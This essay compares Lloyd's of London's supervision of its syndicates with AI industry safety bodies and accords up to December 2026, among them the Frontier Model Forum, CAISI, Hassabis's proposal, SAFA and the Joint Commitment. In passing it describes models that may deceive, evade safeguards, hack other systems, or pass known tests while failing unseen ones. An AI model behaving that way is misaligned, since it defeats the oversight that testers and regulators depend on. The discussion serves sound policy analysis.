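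The syndicate starts underwriting in January 2004. Every quarter Lloyd's compares the syndicate's actual business with its approved plan, class by class (Lloyd's, *Franchise Quarterly Monitoring*, 2003). In April the agent must also work out what the syndicate would lose in a set of imagined disasters. One might be a Florida hurricane that would produce £80 million of claims before reinsurance.

If the price of property cover halved and the underwriter sold twice as much of it, as syndicates could do unnoticed in the 1980s, his premiums would still match the plan. But the disaster exercise would show that the same hurricane now produces £160 million of claims.

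### Restricting and closing syndicates

Rolf Tolle, the first franchise performance director, said that 42% of the first round of plans, for 2003, had caused major problems when his staff checked them, and that agents had to resubmit a third of them for technical reasons (Insurance Times). His staff still cleared more than two-thirds within two days, which left little time to challenge the underwriting.

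The threat of closure was real, though, and Miller describes two cases from the first years. One was Syndicate 102, which had lost heavily on several ventures, including insurance for the cargo of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and whose owner could not or would not put in more capital. Lloyd's closed it with the FSA's support, as a careful regulator anywhere might have done.

The French insurer Groupama was willing to back Syndicate 2241 for 2004. The syndicate took shares of 30% to 50% or more in the ships it insured, which could mean £600,000 to £1 million on a ship worth £2 million. It had lost 35% on its 2000 account and expected to lose 55% on the next one. Lloyd's would not accept this way of doing business, so the syndicate stopped underwriting and its business moved elsewhere. Lord Strathcona had praised Lloyd's in 1982 for letting Names choose high risks, but by 2004 even a large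 company that understood the risk could not make that choice there. Lloyd's had a reason besides protecting the investor, since heavy losses damage the reputation that every syndicate relies on and may fall on the Central Fund.

Some chief executives were furious about the new regime. One company complained of being "screamed at down the phone", according to Insurance Times' *Exasperated bosses slam franchise board's 'heavy-handed' approach*. When Tolle retired in 2009, tributes came in from across the market. Insurance Journal's *Praise and Honors for Lloyd's Retiring Franchise Director Rolfe Tolle* (2009) quotes Lloyd's own website, which credited him with higher standards that had impressed the credit rating agencies. People tend to be generous at retirements, but senior underwriters were by then praising him for discipline.

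Miller thought the real test would come when prices fell. It had been easy to reject a few bad plans in good years. In a downturn, Lloyd's would have to tell profitable, well-connected insurers to shrink, and some could threaten to take their business elsewhere. Tolle said capacity might have to fall by as much as half from its peak.

### Decile 10

Prices did fall for several years before 2018, and Lloyd's did not shrink.

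| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | £29.9 billion | £33.6 billion | £35.5 billion |
| Result before tax | £2.1 billion profit | £2.0 billion loss | £1.0 billion loss |
| Combined ratio | 97.9% | 114% | 104.5% |
| Ratio against similar insurers | 0.7 points better | 6.6 points worse | 3.7 points worse |

The combined ratio is claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums, so a ratio above 100% means an underwriting loss. The table's figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Lloyd's, and most of the rest come from Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's turnaround gains ground as 'evolution' unveiled with 2018 results*. Premiums rose by almost 19% in two years, partly because the pound weakened.

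Natural disasters, which plan approval could not have prevented, caused much of the loss in both 2017 and 2018. But they hit other insurers too, and Lloyd's did worse, perhaps partly because it had taken on more catastrophe risk. Its lead over its rivals had already shrunk from 5.4 points in 2015 to 0.7 in 2016. Yet every syndicate had needed Lloyd's approval for its annual plan since 2003, and all of these syndicates had received it.

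Lloyd's began a review of unprofitable business in 2017 and made it much tougher in 2018 under Jon Hancock, its performance management director. Every syndicate had to fix or give up the worst-performing 10% of its business, which Lloyd's called Decile 10. Syndicates with three consecutive years of underwriting losses had to produce a recovery plan. Lloyd's also identified eight classes of insurance that were doing badly across the market, including cargo, yachts and hulls (Insurance Times' *Lloyd's will continue its review of poorly performing portfolios into this year*).

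Lloyd's said the planning round for 2019 removed almost £3 billion of poor business, a little over 8% of the previous year's premiums. Dyson and Rupawala (2019) found in *Exits and cutbacks as Lloyd's of London profit crackdown takes hold* that eight syndicates stopped trading at the end of 2018. One belonged to the Standard Club, a mutual insurer of ships, and had a combined ratio of 159.6%, meaning it spent about £160 for every £100 of premium. The club withdrew its support after what the syndicate's annual report called a "protracted challenge" to get the 2019 plan approved. Another syndicate, run by Barbican, won approval only after agreeing to leave several classes of business. Gangcuangco, in *Syndicate gets Lloyd's nod for plan that includes market exits*, took this as a sign that the crackdown was working.

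Lloyd's did not shrink every managing agent with bad results. Apollo had a combined ratio of 132.5% in 2018, but its capacity rose from £260 million to £430 million for 2019. Most of the increase came from a new syndicate that reinsured motor risks from the sharing economy. This exception may have been sensible, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Lloyd's had made it for a good reason.

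Hancock admitted that Lloyd's had had "some catching up to do" (Reinsurance News). The franchise's central control failed to hold underwriters back while prices were falling, as Miller had feared, but it let Lloyd's correct the problem within about two years while trading normally. If Lloyd's had still had three-year accounts and a committee that left underwriting to underwriters, it would have found the problem later and could have done less about it.

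### From minimum standards to principles

Business plans cover what a syndicate intends to insure. Lloyd's also set minimum standards for how a managing agent ran itself. These were binding under its byelaws and came with long guidance on how to meet them. The standard on customers, which Lloyd's attached to a letter to the FCA, *Product value and coronavirus* (2020), ran to more than 40 pages. It required an agent, for example, to review a product promptly if a serious problem appeared, and to record the review so that someone who had not taken part could understand it. Agents could depart from the guidance if they could show that they still met the requirement.

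In the early 2020s Lloyd's replaced this approach with 13 broad principles. Lloyd's (2024), in *Principles for doing business at Lloyd's*, argues that an agent can tick off every item on a list and still miss its purpose. The principles therefore describe results. The one on reserving, for example, requires a robust process for estimating future claims. When a syndicate takes over old liabilities through reinsurance to close, another principle requires it to charge enough to pay them off. Underwriters in the 1970s and 1980s often failed to do this.

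Lloyd's expects more of syndicates that matter more to the risk in question. A table called the maturity matrix describes up to four levels of practice for each part of a principle: foundational, intermediate, established and advanced. A syndicate that sells a lot of hurricane cover might have to reach the advanced level for catastrophe exposure, while one that sells very little might need only the foundational level, which is the minimum for every syndicate.

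Each March the agent's board has to state formally which levels it has reached. Lloyd's makes its own assessment and puts each syndicate into one of five categories, from outperforming to unacceptable. A syndicate's category can be no higher than its lowest result on the four principles that count most: underwriting profitability, reserving, governance and culture. A very profitable syndicate with weak reserves therefore gets a poor rating. Lloyd's intervenes in syndicates in the lower categories, more severely the lower they are, and gives the best ones an easier planning process and more room to grow.

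This seems a good way to supervise over a hundred syndicates of very different sizes, as long as the supervisors are skilled and willing to say no. But it relies heavily on their judgement. An outsider can check whether an agent has carried out a required review, but it is much harder to check whether the agent's governance is "established". The PRA and the FCA therefore probably matter more under the principles than they did under the detailed standards.

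### How much credit the standards deserve

Lloyd's made a pre-tax profit of £10.59 billion in 2025, and its return on capital exceeded 20% for the third year running (Dyson, 2026). Lloyd's (2026) reported a combined ratio of 90.8% for the first half of 2026 and said that the central funds that back all the syndicates were about five times what the rules require.

Higher prices explain much of this. Insurance prices rose for several years after 2018, and an average underwriter looks good when prices are rising. The franchise was also lucky to start in 2003, close to the top of an earlier cycle. Investment profits also help. In the first half of 2026 they came to £1.8 billion, almost as much as the £1.9 billion from underwriting.

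The change from Names with unlimited liability to companies with limited liability did the most to stop losses from ruining people. A loss like the one in 2017 would have bankrupted some Names in 1990. In 2017 it fell mostly on companies, and it would have done so even if Lloyd's had never reviewed a business plan.

The effect of the standards is harder to separate from that of the public regulator, because the FSA took over only 13 months before the franchise began. Agents may have obeyed Tolle partly because they also needed the FSA's authorisation. Still, the FSA's main concern was that policyholders got paid. Syndicate 2241 had a backer ready to pay its claims, and it was Lloyd's that objected to its plan.

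Comparing Lloyd's with similar insurers removes some of the effect of prices, since they faced much the same market. Lloyd's did better than those insurers from 2014 to 2016 and worse in 2017 and 2018. The gap narrowed in 2018, but Decile 10 can explain little of that, because most of the cuts applied to business for 2019. The evidence that central standards raised average profits is therefore fairly weak. There is better evidence that they gave Lloyd's a way to find and stop its worst underwriters, which it had badly needed in the 1980s.

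Prices are falling again. They dropped by 6.7% in the first half of 2026, while the volume of business grew by 15.8%. That growth looks uncomfortably like the years before 2017, although Lloyd's did reject £5.1 billion of business in 2025. Its chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, said it was becoming more selective as prices softened (Scottish Financial News' *Lloyd's of London profits drop to £3.5bn as premiums rise*).

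The PRA has put general insurers, including Lloyd's, through a stress test. In *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), Lloyd's presents the results as a sign of the market's resilience. On 4 November 2026 Lloyd's announced a simpler structure, meant to make the market cheaper to trade in while preserving its standards of oversight (Lloyd's). It is bringing all its oversight into a single function under Rachel Turk, according to *Lloyd's shakes up oversight operations* (McGee, 2026).

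## Industry bodies for frontier AI safety, 2023 to December 2026

Lloyd's must approve a syndicate's business plan before the syndicate may trade. By early December 2026 no industry body had a comparable power to stop a frontier lab from releasing a model. Since 2023 the labs had made several sets of joint promises, founded one permanent organisation and started planning another with more ambitious functions.

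### Promises and a forum

In July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce voluntary safety promises, according to the White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The administration said in the same document that it was also developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

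The companies agreed to test new models for dangers before release, using outside experts as well as their own staff, and to report publicly on what the models could do. They also agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market.

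No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises, which came with no budget or right of inspection. Each company decided for itself how much testing was enough, so a lab could say it had kept its word whether it gave outside experts two days with a model or two months. The companies meant the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues, but Congress has still not passed a law that does.

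One of the promises was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its members. The founders said they would settle its charter, governance and funding themselves, through a working group and an executive board, and appoint an advisory board to bring in other views. Membership was open to companies that built and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and would contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

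The Forum publishes papers on how to test models for dangerous abilities and how a lab can write its own safety policy. It and charitable donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. For example, if one lab discovers a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn the others before people try it on their models. This agreement is probably worth having, because competitors would not ordinarily tell one another about such embarrassing flaws.

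But the Forum has only the information its members choose to share. It cannot inspect a model without the member's consent or delay a release. Membership is useful, but a company can leave and go on selling the same products. A managing agent that leaves Lloyd's loses far more, because it can no longer use the market's name, licences or Central Fund.

### A consortium inside government

In February 2024 the US Department of Commerce launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help develop ways of testing AI and managing its risks. Its more than 200 members included the main frontier labs, universities and civil society groups. The AI Safety Institute, which ran the consortium, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Members signed research agreements with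 NIST and contributed expertise to working groups, while public money paid for the institute's staff.

The labs had much less control over the consortium than over the Forum, but the consortium had no more power over them than the Forum did. Its working groups contributed to guidance that companies were free to ignore. Membership did not give NIST the right to examine a company's models. The institute obtained access separately in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily agreed to let it test major new models before and after release.

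In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. It did not need Congress's approval because no statute had fixed the institute's purpose. The public regulator that took over supervision of Lloyd's in 2001 was more secure because an Act of Parliament set its powers and duties.

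### Voluntary testing before release

In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. (*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates it to 1 June, while other accounts say 2 June.) According to *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), an anonymous blog post, the order provided for voluntary review of new models up to 30 days before public release. It also directed the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score models, and keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass.

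Even this voluntary scheme had opponents. The White House abruptly cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, reportedly warned the president about voluntary review. OpenAI wanted legislation, and on 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

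On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. The blogger Goryachev lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants in the resulting framework, and writes that the companies helped set the threshold above which it covers a model.

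If that is right, the largest labs helped decide which models the government would ask to see, under terms their smaller competitors could not read. Keeping the rulebook private may be sensible where it describes how to test for cyberattacks, but it also means nobody outside can tell whether a lab has followed it. The period of "up to 30 days" is also only a maximum, so a lab that handed over a model on a Monday and released it that Friday could still have complied.

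Companies could also join other organisations. In late July Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members define their own security standards. Underwriters had to follow a single rulebook to trade at Lloyd's, whereas an AI company that finds one voluntary body too demanding can join another or none at all.

### Hassabis's design

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind, published a much more detailed plan in July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argues that AI as capable as people in every area is probably only a few years away, and that companies and countries are racing towards it faster than anyone can understand it. Because even experts disagree about what will happen, he wants a system of testing that can become stricter as the risks grow.

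He proposes that the United States create a standards body much like FINRA, under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for scarce specialists and large amounts of computing power.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". If it set the threshold at 60% on a test of hacking skills, a university's model that scored 35% would be exempt from the process. A company whose model scored 70% would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, vet key staff, protect itself against hackers and spend enough on safety research. The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country.

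A capability test makes more sense than a list of companies, because a newcomer can catch up quickly. But it is hard to decide how the threshold should change over time. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI. If it raised the threshold to 80% as the best models improved, a new company's model that scored 70% would escape review, although it could do as much damage as a model that needed review a year earlier. A fixed threshold would avoid this but would eventually require review of a great many ordinary models. Hassabis does not say which he would prefer.

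At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share new models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests. It would measure a model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would also check for good practices, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable to people.

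The labs would help to write the first tests, which the body might update every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model on them. For example, a model that has learned to refuse 500 known requests for help with a weapon might score perfectly and still answer a request it hasn't seen.

Once the assessments had proved effective, labs could be required to pass them before deploying a model in the American market. If testers found that a model could break into hospital computer systems without human help, the body could warn the lab during the voluntary stage, but the lab could still release the model. Once the assessments were mandatory, the lab would have to fix the problem or keep the model off the market. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious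 enough.

The mandatory stage would work rather like the approval of business plans at Lloyd's since 2003, though Hassabis does not make that comparison. In both, a central body can refuse something before it does harm, and a company that leaves loses its market. Federal oversight might also help with a slowdown, since competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

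Hassabis's proposal is weakest on how voluntary testing would become mandatory. He thinks a mandate "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but he sets no date and does not say who would decide that they work. Labs that disliked the results would have a reason to argue that the tests were not ready. Industry bodies can also be slow to reform. Lloyd's, for example, took more than two decades to act on Cromer's advice to admit companies.

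Review before release could also come too late. Several of the incidents that worried people in 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models, and a lab can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Hassabis's plan to coordinate a slowdown might cover testing and internal use, but the 30-day review would not.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that can block releases. His agency and Hassabis's body in its mandatory stage could both keep the hospital-hacking model off the market. Public officials would make that decision under Amodei's plan, while under Hassabis's an organisation funded mostly by industry would make it, with officials supervising. Either body would presumably need legislation to be secure, because a later president can cancel an executive order.

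### From a federal plan to SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller competitor, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

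On 24 September The Information reported the planned body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its report relied on people familiar with the plan, and the companies have not published a charter. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article in Chinese, relays The Information's reporting in detail.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, which fits that account. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

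The labs kept much of Hassabis's design and lost the part that was meant to supervise them.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Models covered | Those above benchmark thresholds | Those above thresholds that SAFA has still to set |
| Testing before release | By the body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Support for third-party testing; SAFA's own role undecided |
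| After release | Labs help to fix critical vulnerabilities | Common rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
| Outside auditors | The body encourages them | SAFA sets their qualifications |
| If a model fails | No penalty at first; later no US deployment | Not stated |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not announced |

SAFA would also spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, which could be one of its most useful jobs. If a lab has promised outside testing, a standard could specify how long the testers must have, what access they need and whether they may publish what they find. People could then see when a lab had broken its promise, which was hard with the promises of 2023.

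Common rules for reporting incidents could help in a similar way. A lab might now treat a model's unauthorised entry into another company's computer as a serious incident, a minor bug or not worth mentioning. If every lab had to report the same kinds of event, somebody could count them and notice a pattern. Lloyd's suffered badly because nobody added up its asbestos claims. But reports to SAFA would help outsiders only if it published them or passed them to a government, and it is not clear that it would do either.

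The plan to certify auditors deserves some caution. The approved auditors at Lloyd's were qualified, but they signed accounts for syndicates with far too little in reserve because they could not predict what asbestos would cost. AI testing has a comparable problem, because a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, and methods for predicting this are still poor. A certificate might show that an auditor can run today's tests competently without showing that those tests can detect the danger.

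The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add to its evaluations. The division of work between the two bodies is unsettled. The government would keep some view of what the labs were building if SAFA only supplied extra tests and CAISI received the results, but officials would have to rely on the industry's own account if SAFA replaced CAISI's testing.

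Membership is also undecided. SAFA is not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open-source models in its first round, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out would make SAFA easier to start, but a complete system would need to cover Meta. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would have little say in its standards.

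The people under consideration for senior positions include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not formally approached some of them. Well-known outsiders might give SAFA credibility, but a chief executive's independence would depend on who could dismiss them and who controlled the budget. Neither is clear from the published accounts.

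Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the idea, pointing out that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up new bodies. The objection has some force, since three of the Forum's four founders now want a second organisation to do things the first has not done. SAFA would be an advance if labs had to accept its tests and auditors, but The Information's sources described no penalty for refusing.

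As of early December the labs do not appear to have launched SAFA, and the public details still date from September.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA, Trump and six company leaders signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four chief executives, Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Zuckerberg (Meta) and Huang (Nvidia), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump published the accord, which is one page of text and a page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

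The signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promised what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
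- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

In the earlier example of a model that can break into hospital systems, the internal controls should detect this ability, perhaps during training. If they miss it, the internal team or the outside auditor may notice that the monitoring was inadequate. The board committee should then insist on a remedy. The committee could delay the release, but the company's managers could already do that before the accord, and no one outside the company gets a vote.

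The auditor's task is narrow. Under the clause quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as intended, even if the company had designed them to do too little. The reported wording sets no common standard for the controls and does not require a company to publish the audit.

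The accord's monitoring starts during training, so in that respect it covers more than Hassabis's 30-day review. This would matter for the incidents that happened in tests before release. The accord also requires board members to receive safety reports, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told. Good companies may already do all this. At the others, the accord gives employees and investors something specific to ask about.

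Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House had announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that skipped its audits might face a complaint under existing consumer law that it had misled the public, but the accord itself creates no inspector or penalty, and a signatory can drop out at any time.

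Trump justified self-policing partly by saying that the models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to get into them. Fisher's working party at Lloyd's made much the same case for insiders in 1980. The labs do understand their models better than most officials could. But CAISI has been testing frontier models for some time, so their complexity is as much a reason to pay for skilled public testers as to do without them.

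The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and share best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Their meetings could overlap with SAFA's work. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had opposed the federal regulator. The accord created no regulator, which probably made it easier for them to sign. Microsoft, which helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

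People who signed the accord differed on what it achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg also called it a start. Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu wrote that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the year's safety failures.

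### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest agreement is British and much more general. In September 2026, King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. Over the next three months, people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on a set of principles with others from government, universities and charities. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, published the resulting ten principles (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

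Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The foundation does not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation. They have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism (Faisal, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, 2026). A company therefore has nothing to withdraw from, and it would be hard to prove that it had broken a promise to share benefits fairly.

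The principles may still have some influence on companies that want to be seen supporting them, and on governments looking for wording that the industry has already accepted. But they don't give anyone access to a model, and they are less specific than the promises of July 2023, which at least committed the companies to testing their models before release.

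## Conflicts of interest in the AI bodies, judged by what failed at Lloyd's

Most of the people who ran Lloyd's in the 1980s were probably honest. But they controlled its rules, and outsiders bore most of the losses. That history suggests five questions to ask about any body that an industry runs for itself:

1. Who controls the board?
2. Do the firms that pay for the body also write its rules?
3. Who chooses and pays the auditors?
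4. Can the body impose a penalty that a large member cannot refuse?
5. Can people who suffer from the body's mistakes hold it liable?

No published study seems to apply the Lloyd's record to AI at length, so the questions and comparisons here are inferences from that record. FINRA comes first because SAFA's founders used it as their model.

### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to trade securities for customers in the United States has to join FINRA and cannot choose a more lenient body. Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, explains this in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, written for the legal website Lawfare, and puts FINRA's membership at more than 3,000 firms. Their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

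The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry, and it has the final say on FINRA's rules. A minor change, such as one to a reporting form, takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. To rewrite a whole rule, FINRA must first invite public comments and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it from the business permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

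Critics still think FINRA is too soft. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?* FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but in the first year it did not label any. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. (SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not a neutral observer.)

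As reported, SAFA would have voluntary membership and no public supervisor. No one has described any penalties or promised that outsiders would hold most board seats.

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Member companies | Independent majority | Not stated |
| Money | Compulsory fees | Members | Mostly industry | Not announced |
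| Rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | Members agree on guidance | The body, at first with the labs' help | SAFA |
| Checks | FINRA inspects firms itself | None | The body tests models, with outside auditors helping | SAFA sets auditors' qualifications |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | None | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | None described |

### Who controls the board?

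People who worked in the Lloyd's market held 16 of the Council's 28 seats, although most members of Lloyd's were External Names, who did not work in the market. The Frontier Model Forum gives outsiders even less power, since its founders wrote the charter and offered them only an advisory board.

Hassabis's proposed body would do better. In his essay he promises only some independent members, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants a majority of them to be independent. The reports about SAFA do not specify how many of its board members would come from outside the labs.

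An independent majority could require a large board. Thomas would give every member company a seat on the board of his version of an AI regulator, which he thinks might have a dozen members. Outvoting them would take at least 13 independent directors. Finding 13 people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to a lab could be difficult, because the field is small and the labs employ many of the people in it.

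Two of SAFA's possible scientific advisers could have conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano is on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Beth Barnes founded METR, which reviews the labs' safety claims. Barnes could advise on the standards that her own organisation has to meet. But both are obvious choices for technical advice, and a rule that excluded everyone with such connections might leave SAFA with advisers who knew much less.

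Directors can also lose their independence after they are appointed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. FINRA's board has more public directors than industry directors, but individual public directors' conflicts of interest can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. In an AI body, for example, a director who hopes to work at a lab next year may already be reluctant to upset it.

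External Names were on a membership list, so they could elect eight members of the Council. With AI, practically anyone could suffer from a dangerous model, and there is no obvious way for everyone to vote for SAFA's directors, so somebody has to choose representatives for them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, which seems a reasonable substitute.

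### Do the firms that pay also write the rules?

The firms at Lloyd's that profited from baby syndicates also dominated the committee that allowed those syndicates to continue until the 1980s. Hassabis's design partly shares this problem, because the labs would provide most of the money and help write the first tests.

The labs are also trying to influence the law, and a company that sincerely wants regulation may still write a version that suits it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was publishing a legislative proposal for testing frontier models and planned to spend substantial money supporting it. A draft Anthropic bill later leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

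Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money out of standard-setting altogether. All three have relevant experience: Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi advised the federal standards agency NIST on AI, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They like the idea of a FINRA-style body under the SEC but would split its work into three parts, each with separate finances:

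- Neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies could go into this work.
- The labs would pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators got comparable results.
- Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. RAND, for example, could contribute its experience of classified security research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

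Suppose a test measures whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. Under this plan, an independently funded group would decide how much help is too much. The labs would pay for the software that runs the test, and a team of outside evaluators would use it and report the result. A lab that disliked the result could not threaten to cut the budget of the group that set the limit.

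At present, each company decides, release by release, whether outsiders may examine its model, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues also want multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access, including access to models that a lab uses only internally. Access to those models would help with the danger that a 30-day review before release would miss.

The proposal does not identify a source for the neutral money. Government funding would make the standards depend on Congress or the administration, and many charitable donors interested in AI safety have their own ties to the labs. Paying for the tools also gives the labs some influence, even if they never touch the standards. Lloyd's monitored syndicates by premium income and so missed the risk building up in the LMX spiral. A lab-funded testing tool could miss risks in a similar way without anyone intending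 it.

There is a good case for industry funding. Testing needs costly computing power and specialists, and as Thomas points out, an industry-funded body could pay market wages because government salary limits would not apply to it. The government's own AI testing centre, CAISI, has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

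Supporters of industry bodies also say that these are quicker to set up than a government regulator. Hassabis told Axios that his could ideally be running before the end of 2026. By early December neither his body nor SAFA appeared to be running, so the advantage is smaller than it looked in July. However, Congress had not created a regulator either.

The history of Lloyd's supports industry funding up to a point. Lloyd's was still industry-funded when it refused to let Syndicate 2241 continue in 2004. Whether a firm can stop paying when it dislikes a decision probably matters more. FINRA's budget averages less than $440,000 per member, and a firm that refuses to pay cannot stay in business as a broker. If three labs each gave SAFA $100 million a year voluntarily, any one of them could remove a third of SAFA's budget by leaving. A levy fixed by law would greatly reduce that danger while still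 using the labs' money.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

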